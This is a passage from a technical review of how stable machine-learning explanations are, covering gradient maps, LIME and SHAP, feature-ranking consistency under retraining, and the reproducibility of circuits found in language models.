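and compare the inputs $(1.00,\,0.99)$ and $(0.99,\,1.00)$. The output is 1.00 for both. At the first input only $x_1$ matters, since a small change in $x_2$ has no effect, so the gradient is $(1,0)$. At the second input only $x_2$ matters and the gradient is $(0,1)$. The distance between the two gradients is $\sqrt2$, the distance between the inputs is $0.01\sqrt2$, and the ratio is 100. If the two coordinates differed by 0.001 instead of 0.01, the ratio would be 1,000.

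Both gradients are correct. The model switches from one feature to the other, so an explainer that gave the same gradient at both inputs would be wrong about at least one of them. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise argue that the gradient maps in their results correctly measure the network's sensitivity before and after the attack, and that the difference between the maps comes from the network.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the switch geometrically. All the inputs for which the network gives a certain output form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface hardly turns the gradient where the surface is nearly flat, but even a short step can turn it by a large angle where the surface bends sharply. In the example, the inputs with output 1 form two straight lines that meet at a right angle at $(1,1)$, and the gradient turns by 90 degrees at that corner.

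Most image networks have many such corners because they are built from a function called the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The maximum of two positive numbers can itself be written as $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. To get a bound, Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLU with a rounded version, $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, called softplus, whose corner gets sharper as $\beta$ grows. They prove that for two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface

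$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d(p,p_0),$$

where $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface nearby, $d$ is the distance measured along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The proof assumes that the gradient does not come arbitrarily close to zero in that neighbourhood.

The bound also suggests a defence in which a copy of the network with a small $\beta$ is used to compute the explanation, while the original network still makes the prediction. In the rounded version of the example, the gradients at $\beta=1$ are about $(0.5025,\,0.4975)$ and $(0.4975,\,0.5025)$, and the ratio falls from 100 to 0.5. For small $\beta$, the ratio is about $\beta/2$. Dombrowski and colleagues found that such smoothing restored the original maps of their manipulated images. An attacker who knows about the smoothing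 can attack the smoothed explainer directly, but with much less success.

Another method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a single-layer network, averaging over a certain kind of noise gives the same result as using softplus. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that explanations from SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME can change only so fast as the input changes. This limit rises with the model's largest gradient and falls as the noise increases, but does not depend on the number of features.

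The more stable explanation can misdescribe the original model near the input. At $(3,1)$, the rounded model with $\beta=1$ gives $x_2$ a score of 0.12, although in the original model $x_2$ could rise by almost 2 without affecting the output. The smoothed score describes average behaviour over a wide neighbourhood, as LIME does with a wide kernel. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model should want to see everything that influenced the output, including unstable reactions to background noise. Someone who wants to learn about the subject the model was trained on should want only the features it uses consistently, and the explanation may then need to be more stable than the model.

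The same explainer should then be more stable on some models than on others. Tolay (2026) found this in *Beyond Detection Accuracy* for programs that detect attacks on internet-connected household and industrial devices. Tolay, an independent researcher, used TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, and accepted a small change to the input only if the label stayed the same and the model's confidence in an attack moved by at most 0.05. The explanations of a random forest were the most stable overall. XGBoost, which also combines many trees, made better predictions overall, but its set of top features changed more.

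### Comparing the explanation with the model's own change

If the model behaves differently at two inputs, their explanations ought to differ. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, tried to build this into the measure. Their scores have the form

$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{\left\|\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|}{\max(\Delta,\ \epsilon_{\min})},$$

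where $x'$ is a nearby input with the same label, the top of the fraction is the percentage change in each feature's score, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. They offer three choices of $\Delta$:

| Measure | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | Percentage change in the input |
| Relative representation stability | Percentage change in the activations of the network's hidden units |
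| Relative output stability | Change in the network's raw output scores |

For all three measures, a high value means the explanation is unstable. The idea is that a large change in the explanation is acceptable if the network's activations or output also changed a lot.

The output version does not help with the maximum. The output is 1.00 at both inputs, so $\Delta$ is zero, the denominator falls to $\epsilon_{\min}$, and the score is enormous even though both gradients are correct. Measuring the change in the network's hidden units works better. Suppose the two hidden units hold $x_2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. Between the two inputs they go from $(0.99,\,0.01)$ to $(1.00,\,0)$, so the second unit changes by 100%. This makes $\Delta$ about 1, compared with 0.014 when measured on the input, and the instability score is 70 times lower. But the score now depends on how the network is built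 as well as on what it computes. If the same function is written as $x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, one hidden unit starts at zero, so its percentage change is undefined. The numerator also contains an undefined percentage change here, because one of the two features has a score of zero.

Agarwal and colleagues applied the measures to data on German borrowers, American defendants and personal incomes. They took 100 test cases from each dataset and made 50 altered versions of each case. None of the methods was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output measures, beating the other methods by 12.7% on average. The curvature account would lead us to expect roughly this result, because SmoothGrad averages gradients, but the result doesn't establish whether SmoothGrad's scores are more accurate.

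### Stable explanations that are false

An explainer that gives everyone the same list is perfectly stable because it does not use the model. Explainers used in practice can have a milder form of this defect. In *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed testing for it by replacing some or all of a trained network's weights with random numbers, which erases what the network learned in those layers, and producing the explanation again. If the new saliency map looks the same as the original, the original cannot have depended on that learning.

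An explainer's map can look reasonable without depending much on the network. Gradient × input, a common explainer, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. If the image is a white digit on a black background, and black counts as zero, every background pixel scores zero whatever the network's weights are. Even a random network's map would therefore be confined to the shape of the digit, and a person could easily conclude that the network was using the right part of the image. The randomisation test should catch an explainer that only traces outlines, but an inaccurate explainer can still pass, because passing requires only that the weights make some difference to the map.

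*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, showed that a dishonest developer can build a model that discriminates against people while LIME and SHAP give it innocuous explanations. Both explainers query the model on artificial inputs, many of which do not resemble real ones because they combine features that rarely occur together. A bank could train a second classifier to recognise these artificial applicants, then apply a discriminatory rule to applications that look real and a harmless rule to the rest. The harmless rule would handle most of LIME's queries. If that rule were simple, based on, say, years in the present job, LIME's explanation could stay nearly the same over repeated runs and small changes to the application.

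Part of the difficulty is that SHAP's usual way of filling in hidden features makes its scores depend on how the model behaves where there are no real data. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features that are always equal, so all real cases lie on the diagonal of a square. Changing the model only away from the diagonal can change the SHAP scores without changing the prediction for any real case.

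An erasure test may not expose the bank's trick either, because an application with a deleted entry also looks artificial. An auditor would probably do better to take real applications, change only the sex or ethnicity of the applicant, and see whether the decision changes.

### Certificates for a selection of features

An attack or a search can show that an explanation is unstable, but finding no problem proves little. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) offer a guarantee for a different kind of stability. They treat an explanation as a selection of features, such as the patches of a photograph that LIME ranks highest, and mask everything else. In one example, the selected patches were enough for the network to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but uncovering three more patches changed the label to "coral reef".

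An explanation is *hard stable* with radius $r$ if adding any $r$ or fewer features to it leaves the prediction unchanged. Checking this directly takes a lot of computation. If 50 patches are hidden, there are 251,176 ways to uncover at most four. An earlier method avoided the search by replacing the classifier with an average of its predictions on randomly masked inputs, but the guarantee then applied only to the averaged classifier, which was less accurate.

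*Soft stability* asks how often the prediction survives. The stability rate $\tau_r$ is the share of all additions of up to $r$ features that leave the prediction unchanged. To estimate it, Jin and colleagues draw $N$ of these additions at random, each with equal probability, and run the original classifier on them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate if

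$$N\ge\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The required number of samples does not depend on the size of the image or the type of model. An earlier draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* uses a photograph of a cardoon as an example. The label stayed the same in 96.7% of 150 sampled additions of up to four patches, so one can be 90% confident that the true rate is at least 86.7%.

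Fewer samples are enough if they all preserve the prediction. If all $N$ samples do so, and $N\ge\log\delta/\log(1-\varepsilon)$, then with confidence $1-\delta$, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the additions would change the prediction.

| $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ | Samples to estimate the rate | Samples needed if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 22 |
| 5% | 738 | 59 |
| 1% | 26,492 | 459 |

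Jin and colleagues describe the procedure in the last column as certifying hard stability, but that is too strong, because hard stability allows no exceptions. Suppose that one of the 50 hidden patches always changes the label and the others never do. Only 7.8% of the ways to add up to four patches include it, so the stability rate is 92%, and 22 samples would miss the patch about one time in six. The draft mentions the stricter alternative of computing a separate rate for each number of added patches and reporting the lowest.

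The guarantee applies only to the prediction, so it does not limit how much LIME's selection would change if someone altered the photograph, which is what Ghorbani and colleagues tested. An unhelpful explanation can also satisfy the guarantee easily. For example, an explainer that selects the whole image has a stability rate of 100%, because there is nothing left to add.

### What an explanation lets us rule out

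Günther and colleagues ask whether even a correct explanation tells us anything about the model. They start with a set $\mathcal F$ of all the models that are possible given what we already know, for example "all decision trees with at most three levels". After seeing the prediction $f(x_0)$, we can discard every model that gives a different answer at $x_0$. After seeing the explanation too, we can also discard every model that would have received a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step makes the remaining set less complex:

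$$R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}).$$

Here $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit noise. One draws $n$ random inputs, labels each $+1$ or $-1$ by coin toss, and measures how closely the best function in the set matches the labels, averaged over many draws. The constant explainer is not informative under this definition because it never rules out a model.

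The gradient of a linear model is highly informative because, together with the prediction, it determines the whole function. But if we know only that the model is differentiable and its outputs lie between −1 and 1, the gradient is not informative. We can take the function that fits the random labels best and bend it in a tiny neighbourhood of $x_0$ until its gradient at $x_0$ matches the explanation. The random inputs almost certainly lie outside a neighbourhood that small, so the function fits the labels as well as before. This result assumes that the inputs come from a bounded region in which every part has nonzero probability, and that $x_0$ is not on the region's edge.

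SHAP uses information from further away but has a similar problem. It is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but becomes informative for large enough $n$ if the depth has a known limit. To be informative, gradients need a limit on their size and also on how fast they change, which rules out the sharp bends that Dombrowski and colleagues blame for unstable maps.

These results cover only what follows from the explanation and the assumptions. Trained models are probably far less erratic than the worst differentiable function, and someone who has tested a network on thousands of photographs knows more than just that it is differentiable. The positive results are weak for a different reason, because any reduction in complexity counts, however small.

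The developer can also make an explanation informative by adding a statement about its stability. Günther and colleagues consider a gradient explanation that comes with a radius $r$, a number $\delta$, and a guarantee that the gradient changes by at most $\delta$ times the distance between any two inputs within $r$ of $x_0$. Such an explanation is informative even if we otherwise know only that the model is differentiable and its gradients are bounded. For the maximum function at $(1.00,\,0.99)$, the developer could report "$(1,0)$, and no change within a radius of 0.007". This is accurate because the gradient switches to the other feature just beyond that distance, and it shows the reader how small a region the explanation covers. For a large network the guarantee is much harder to check, because the search that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use can show that $\delta$ is too low but cannot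 prove that it is high enough.

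## Retraining on resampled data: which features matter

Banks retrain their models, and a list of the features that matter in lending is of little use if it depends on which old applications were in the training set. Gan and colleagues used tabular data to test whether a method ranks features similarly when trained on a different part of the same data, whether two methods rank them similarly when trained on the same set, and whether more accurate models have more stable rankings. The study also covers clustering and dimension reduction, where the last question does not apply because nothing is predicted.

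### A hundred splits of each dataset

The rankings in the study are global, meaning that they describe a whole model instead of one prediction. Where a method scores single predictions, Gan and colleagues combined its scores over many records. They left out LIME because it is local. That left 14 methods:

| Source of the importance scores | Methods |
|---|---|
| Coefficients of a linear model | Lasso, ridge regression, linear support vector machine |
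| Splits in decision trees | Decision tree, random forest, XGBoost |
| Signals passed back through a neural network | Gradient maps, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, epsilon-LRP |
| Tampering with features and watching the output | Occlusion, permutation, Shapley values |

The methods in the first two rows get their scores from the model itself, so they need no separate explainer. The other eight are post-hoc. Permutation, for example, shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much the model's error rises. Gan and colleagues applied permutation and Shapley values to several kinds of model, including random forests and neural networks.

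They used 13 datasets for classification and 13 for regression, where the model predicts a number. The smallest has 7 features and the largest more than 13,000. For each dataset, they trained a model on a random 70% of the records, tested its accuracy on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. Any two of these training sets share 70% of their records on average, so the training data changes moderately from one run to the next.

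To compare two rankings they mainly used the average overlap of the top ten features,

$$\mathrm{AO}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=1}^{10}\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d},$$

where $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the first $d$ features in each ranking. Unlike the Jaccard index, this measure gives more weight to the top places. Two lists that differ only in the order of the first two features score 0.90, while two that differ only in the order of the last two score 0.99.

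### Accurate models with unstable rankings

The consistency of the feature rankings varied widely with the method and the data. On a genomics dataset called DNase, permutation applied to a random forest scored over 0.9, and every other method scored below 0.3. Ridge regression scored 0.806 on gene activity in tumours but 0.224 on DNase. Across all datasets, random forests and permutation applied to them gave the most consistent rankings, while Shapley values and the neural-network methods gave the least consistent.

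Some of these differences have little to do with the methods. Two random rankings of $p$ features have an expected average overlap of $5.5/p$ if $p$ is at least ten. This is practically zero for thousands of genes, but 0.42 for the 13 features of the study's wine dataset, where most methods scored around 0.9. The neural networks were trained very little, with two passes through the data for classification and ten for regression, and their Shapley values contain sampling noise. Because Gan and colleagues stopped any method that needed more than 12 hours for one repeat, the averages for permutation and Shapley values leave out some of the largest datasets.

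Different methods agreed even less about which features matter. In classification, the rankings from most pairs of methods had an average overlap of 0.2 to 0.3, although every pair of models gave the same label in more than 70% of test cases. The linear support vector machine and ridge regression agreed on 91.7% of labels, but their feature rankings overlapped by only 0.34. Different definitions of importance cannot explain much of that gap, since both methods rank features by the size of their coefficients.

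For the third question, Gan and colleagues plotted stability against accuracy for each dataset and fitted a line through the methods. The slope was statistically significant for two of the 13 classification datasets and two of the 13 regression datasets. One of those four results came from neural networks that scored almost zero on both accuracy and stability. When they instead fitted a line for each method across datasets, no slope was significant. They conclude that there is no association, which is a bit too strong. The regression slopes for the methods all seemed positive, and with about a dozen points per line, a modest association would be easy to miss. The results do show that an accurate model can have an unstable ranking, so a model's accuracy is not enough reason to trust its explanation.

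### Why the ranking moves when the accuracy does not

A leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements shows the problem in an extreme form. The task is to distinguish two types of the disease. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, trained a model on three different splits of these data. All three models classified their test patients perfectly, but their top three genes according to SHAP differed. Probably many genes can separate the two types, and 72 patients are too few to favour one set over another.

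The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as every model of a given class whose error is within some tolerance $\epsilon$ of a satisfactory reference model's error. When models in this set give different answers for the same person, this is called predictive multiplicity, and it can be measured by the share of test cases on which they disagree. Models can also reach the same answer from different features, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity. For example, two models might both refuse the applicant, one because of her debts and the other because of her missed payments.

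Correlated features are a common source of such rivals. Suppose the bank records each applicant's income twice, once from payslips and once from tax returns, and the two columns are nearly identical. A sparse model such as the lasso gains almost nothing from the second column, so it keeps whichever one happens to fit the training sample slightly better. Say that the column it keeps has an importance of 0.6 and debts have 0.4. After retraining, the top feature is payslip income half the time and tax-return income the other half, so the probability that two retrained models agree on the top feature is

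$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12.$$

With $q$ near-duplicates it would be $1/q$. Yet the two models make almost the same predictions, and the pair's joint importance is 0.6 every time. The bank could safely report that income matters most, but it would be wrong to single out payslip income.

Faletto and Bien (2022) proved in *Cluster Stability Selection* that the lasso behaves like this in a simple case. Their model has a hidden quantity, two equally good noisy measurements of it, and a third, less important feature. With high probability, the lasso first picks one of the two measurements, each equally likely, and then picks the third feature before the other measurement. The proof assumes that the measurement noise shrinks as the dataset grows and that the hidden quantity is not too dominant.

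Ridge regression instead divides the weight about equally between near-duplicates. The weights are then stable, with each income column getting 0.3 in every retrained model, but debts now rank first with 0.4. The bank's choice of model has changed the apparent main reason for its decisions from income to debts, while hardly changing the predictions.

Models that combine many trees can have the lasso's problem in another form. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that if the first tree happens to use payslip income, that column gains a slight advantage over its twin in fitting the remaining errors, and the advantage builds up over thousands of trees. In their simulations, adding trees to a single model concentrated importance on fewer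 of the equally useful features in a group. A single model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible rankings of all the methods they tested.

### Keeping the features that recur

The statistician Bin Yu made stability under reasonable changes to the data a general requirement for data analysis in *Stability* (2013), which grew out of her 2012 lecture. *Veridical Data Science* (2019), written with Karl Kumbier, lists stability with predictability and computability as minimum requirements and calls stability "a prerequisite for knowledge". According to *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025), analysts should check stability as often as their resources allow and document each check. The principle leaves open how to phrase the conclusion being tested. In the example above, "payslip income matters most" fails the test, but "income matters most" passes.

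An earlier procedure by Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, puts the idea into practice for feature selection. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random half of the records, without replacement.
2. Run the lasso on that half with a range of penalties, and note which features it selects at each penalty.
3. Repeat this many times. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest 100 subsamples, according to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014).
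4. Compute the share of subsamples in which each feature was selected, and keep the features whose share exceeds a cutoff $\pi$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9, for at least one penalty.

The procedure comes with a limit on mistakes. If $p$ is the number of features and $q$ the average number selected per subsample over the whole range of penalties, the expected number of irrelevant features that get through is at most

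$$\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

With 4,088 genes, 20 selected per subsample and a cutoff of 0.9, the upper bound on the expected number of falsely selected genes is 0.12, or about one in every eight analyses. At a cutoff of 0.6, it rises to 0.49. The proof assumes that the irrelevant features are statistically interchangeable and that the lasso does no worse than guessing. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that the first assumption is stronger than one would like.

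They tested the procedure by predicting vitamin production in 115 bacterial samples from measurements of 4,088 genes. To create features that were certainly irrelevant, they shuffled the measurements of all but six genes among the samples. The ordinary lasso, with its penalty chosen for predictive accuracy, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes chosen were all unshuffled. A variant that adds randomness to the lasso itself selected all six unshuffled genes before any shuffled one.

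However, stability selection can drop important information when features are near-duplicates. The bank's two income columns split the selections between them, so each is selected in about half the subsamples and misses a cutoff of 0.6, while debts pass easily. Stability selection would therefore drop income, although income mattered most in every model. Faletto and Bien found the same vote-splitting in a simulation with ten noisy measurements of a strong hidden signal. The lasso selected many of the weaker features more often than those ten measurements, and for most model sizes the features from stability selection predicted worse than those from the lasso alone.

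Their remedy, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann had already mentioned as an option, is to count how often the lasso selects *at least one* member of a group. In the bank's case this gives income a share of 100%. The analyst then replaces the group with an average of its members, weighted, for instance, by how often each was selected. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) points out that the results depend heavily on how the analyst groups the features in advance. Grouping is easy for two records of the same income but much harder for thousands of partly correlated genes.

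### Importance over many good models

Another approach measures how important a feature is across all of the many good models. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes several versions. Model class reliance gives the lowest and highest importance that a feature has in any model in the Rashomon set. For the bank's lasso models, the range would be 0 to 0.6 for each income column and exactly 0.4 for debts. These ranges show that a good model can leave out either income column, but not that it must use at least one of them. Variable importance clouds keep this information because they record the importance of all features together for each model.

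The ranges also depend on which kinds of model the analyst includes. In *CASHomon Sets* (2026), a feature about prior offences had a scaled importance near zero or near one in most near-optimal decision trees. When the comparison included other kinds of model, many values were between 0.25 and 0.6.

Caraker and colleagues average the scores instead. Their method, DASH, trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings, restricting each tree to between 10% and 50% of the features. It discards models that predict much worse than the best, chooses up to 30 that use the features as differently as possible, and averages their SHAP values. On breast-cancer data, where the radius, perimeter and area of a tumour are almost the same information, DASH raised the stability score from 0.376 for a single model to 0.925. Simply retraining with different seeds and averaging reached 0.862, so most of the improvement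 came from averaging independently trained models.

Averaging also has drawbacks. In the bank's case, it gives each income column 0.3 and ranks debts first, although none of the lasso models does. More importantly, the applicant's refusal came from only one model. Suppose that model uses payslip income and the bank has mistyped that figure. An average over many models would give half the credit for income to the tax return, which this model does not use. Averaging makes sense for a scientist who wants to know which genes are related to a disease, but an applicant needs an explanation of the model behind their refusal.

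### Reporting the spread as well as the average

*RoSHAP* keeps the variation between retrained models and reports it. Xiang and colleagues draw a bootstrap sample, train a model on it, and compute SHAP values for the records that the sample left out. For each feature $j$ they add up the absolute SHAP values to get a total $U_j$. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of $U_j$, which they summarise as

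$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j},$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of models in which the feature has no influence at all, $m_j$ is the median of the nonzero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all the totals. The score is high for features that models use often, strongly and consistently.

In a simulation with 600 records and 1,000 features, only ten features were informative. The score ranked eight of them in the top 12, with either 1,000 or ten bootstrap models. With a single model, SHAP ranked five in the top 12 (Xiang and colleagues count four, but their ranking has a fifth in twelfth place). It gave the most informative feature a score of zero and ranked it 669th. This is good evidence for retraining more than once, but weaker evidence for the score's formula, because the simulation compared it with scores from single models rather than with a plain average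 of SHAP values over the same bootstrap models.

The formula also lowers the scores of near-duplicate features. If the importances in the bank's example are totals, each income column has $P_0=0.5$, $m=0.6$ and $s=0.3$, which gives a score of 0.6. A minor feature with a median of only 0.1 but a standard deviation of 0.01 would score 1.0 and rank above both. The full distribution is more useful than the score here because it has peaks at 0 and 0.6, which suggests that another feature can replace the column.

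Those two peaks also undermine a proposed shortcut. Xiang and colleagues prove that $U_j$ becomes approximately normal as the number of records grows, so a handful of models would be enough to estimate its distribution. The proof assumes that the SHAP values of different records are independent. But all the records in one run share a model, and if that model ignores payslip income, they all get a SHAP value of zero for it. Adding more records would not remove the two peaks. Xiang and colleagues also found that the approximation failed on the leukaemia data, because a few patients can dominate the variance.

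### Using a model that people can read

A more radical response is to stop explaining complicated models and use simple ones instead. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019. In Leonelli's summary (*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, 2026), Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations are unstable and often unfaithful to the model, and that they give no formal guarantee of accountability. Leonelli adds that the instability is "structural" because it results from approximating a complex function with a simpler one, so no improved explainer could remove it.

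The study by Gan and colleagues is a useful test of whether approximation makes explanations unstable, because it includes models that people can read directly. The coefficients of a lasso or ridge model are the model itself, so they approximate nothing. Feature rankings based on these coefficients still changed after retraining, and on average they were less stable than the rankings from random forests, which people cannot read. Approximation cannot have caused the instability of the coefficient rankings. Leonelli is mainly concerned with explanations that change after a small change to the input, but even there the diagnosis of approximation is too general, because exact gradients can also change abruptly.

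The test results weaken Rudin's other two objections much less. A bank that uses a sparse linear model can state exactly which columns counted against the applicant and by how much, and this remains true of the model used to refuse her even if next month's model uses other columns. The study also suggests that the bank might not lose much accuracy. Linear and tree-based models scored above 0.9 on most of the classification datasets, although single decision trees did worse when there were very many features. But a readable model cannot explain why the bank chose it over an equally accurate one that might have approved her.

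Leonelli argues that Rudin's choice no longer exists for many uses of large language models, because a decision tree cannot perform the same tasks. Leonelli proposes using the language model to extract facts from documents and a Bayesian network to reason from those facts. The network is a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, which experts draw up in advance. In a claim for benefits, the language model would extract facts such as employment status, income and residence, and the network would work out whether the claimant is eligible. Leonelli concedes that translating text into the network's variables is the most uncertain part of the design. A claimant could see that the network had treated her as employed and dispute it, but she would not know why the language model had interpreted her letter that way.

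## Resampling the prompts: circuits in language models

Resampling can also test explanations of a model without retraining it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings, try to find the small part of a language model's computation that carries out a particular behaviour. They call this part a circuit. They find it by running the model on example prompts, so a different set of prompts might lead them to a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how often this happens.

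Their smallest model, GPT-2 small, has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components read. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph, with an edge wherever one component reads another's output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and a circuit is a subset of these edges.

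### Scoring an edge

Consider the prompt "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Anna". To find out whether an edge matters for this answer, researchers use activation patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the value that passes along each edge.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, for example one with different names, and save those values too.
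3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the value on one edge with its value from the corrupted run, and record how much the output changes.

If $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one and $M_e$ the value on edge $e$, the edge's score is

$$S(e,x,x')=Y\bigl(x,\,M_e(x')\bigr)-Y\bigl(x,\,M_e(x)\bigr),$$

where $Y$ measures the output, for instance as the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Tom". If patching an edge lowers $Y$ from 3.0 to 1.2, the edge gets a score of −1.8.

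Scoring every edge this way takes two runs per edge and prompt, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the score with a gradient:

$$S(e,x,x')\approx\bigl(M_e(x')-M_e(x)\bigr)\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial M_e}.$$

EAP scores all the edges for a prompt with two forward passes and one backward pass. But a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and patching can make a large change. Suppose $Y=\min(M_e,1)$ and patching lowers $M_e$ from 2 to 0. The output falls by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP scores the edge's effect as zero.

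EAP-IG instead uses integrated gradients, averaging the gradient at several points between the two prompts. If $M_e$ falls steadily between them, the average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives the right answer, −1.

This can still go wrong when the edge's value changes unevenly. Suppose $Y=M_e^2$ and $M_e=t^3$, where $t$ goes from 0 to 1 between the two prompts. The output changes by 1, but EAP-IG gives 1/2 because it weights all points equally, including the early ones, where $M_e$ hardly moves. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, weight each gradient by how far the edge's value moves at that point, which gives 1. They compared the circuits from four samples of 1,000 prompts each and found that their method, CEAP, was at least about as consistent as EAP-IG, and often more consistent.

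### From scores to a circuit

These scores are for one prompt. To get a circuit for the whole task, researchers usually average each edge's scores over all the prompts, keep the edges whose averages are furthest from zero, and drop any that no longer connect to the rest. They then run the model with original values on the circuit's edges and replacement values, such as those from corrupted prompts, on all the others. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which this modified model gives a different answer from the original model.

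| Step | What can change the circuit |
|---|---|
| Choosing the prompts | Which examples happen to be in the set |
| Corrupting them | Whether other names, random noise or average values replace the originals |
| Scoring the edges | Exact patching or one of the approximations |
| Combining the scores | The mean or the median over prompts |
| Selecting the edges | The cut-off |

Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching scores for GPT-2 small on two tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise to scores that already varied.

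If the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce it to 5% of the mean, so an edge with a very large effect will easily stay in the circuit. Edges near the cut-off are less stable, because a slightly different set of prompts can swap those just above it with those just below, much as new random draws can swap nearly tied features in LIME and SHAP.

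### A hundred bootstrap datasets

The experiment used three tasks. The models had to complete sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, choose a verb that agreed with its subject, and complete sentences about a period of years with a later year than the one given. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a model from Meta with about a billion parameters) and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions.

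Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the original prompts and ran EAP-IG on each. They also ran it on fresh datasets from the programs that generate the prompts and, for every task except verb agreement, on paraphrased prompts. The table gives their averages. Its last two columns give averages over only the five combinations of model and task for which they report all three kinds of resampling.

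| Prompts | Jaccard index | Circuit error | Jaccard index, same five | Circuit error, same five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

On the same five combinations, the circuits from paraphrases and those from fresh datasets have nearly equal errors. Overall, the circuits from paraphrases seem to have half the error, but almost entirely because the paraphrases leave out verb agreement, where the Llama circuits did very badly.

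The low overlap under the bootstrap is harder to explain. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the kind of prompt. But the bootstrap is meant to imitate collecting fresh data, so with datasets of the same size and kind, the two should produce about the same variation. For Llama-3.2-1B on the sentences with two names, the circuit error was 0.66 under the bootstrap and only 0.15 with fresh datasets, a difference far too large for sampling noise. The fresh datasets probably differed in some other way, perhaps in size.

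The averages also combine very different results across tasks. GPT-2 small's circuit for verb agreement had a perfect Jaccard index of 1.00, but it consisted of a single edge. Without that circuit, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50. The two Llama models also had their most stable bootstrap circuits on verb agreement, at 0.66 and 0.69. These circuits were fairly reproducible but were poor explanations, since they disagreed with the full model on 75% to 80% of prompts.

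Changing the settings on fixed data could change the circuit even more. For the task with years, Méloux and colleagues compared seven settings on the instruction-trained Llama model. One circuit shared only three edges with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven, which gave a Jaccard index of 0.086. The index was low partly because the circuits differed in size, with 10 and 28 edges. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36.

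In an extreme case from the ordinary Llama model, two settings produced circuits of 7 and 448 edges, with an index of 0.016. That is the highest value possible for those sizes, so the larger circuit must have contained all seven edges of the smaller one, and the index was low because the circuits differed so much in size.

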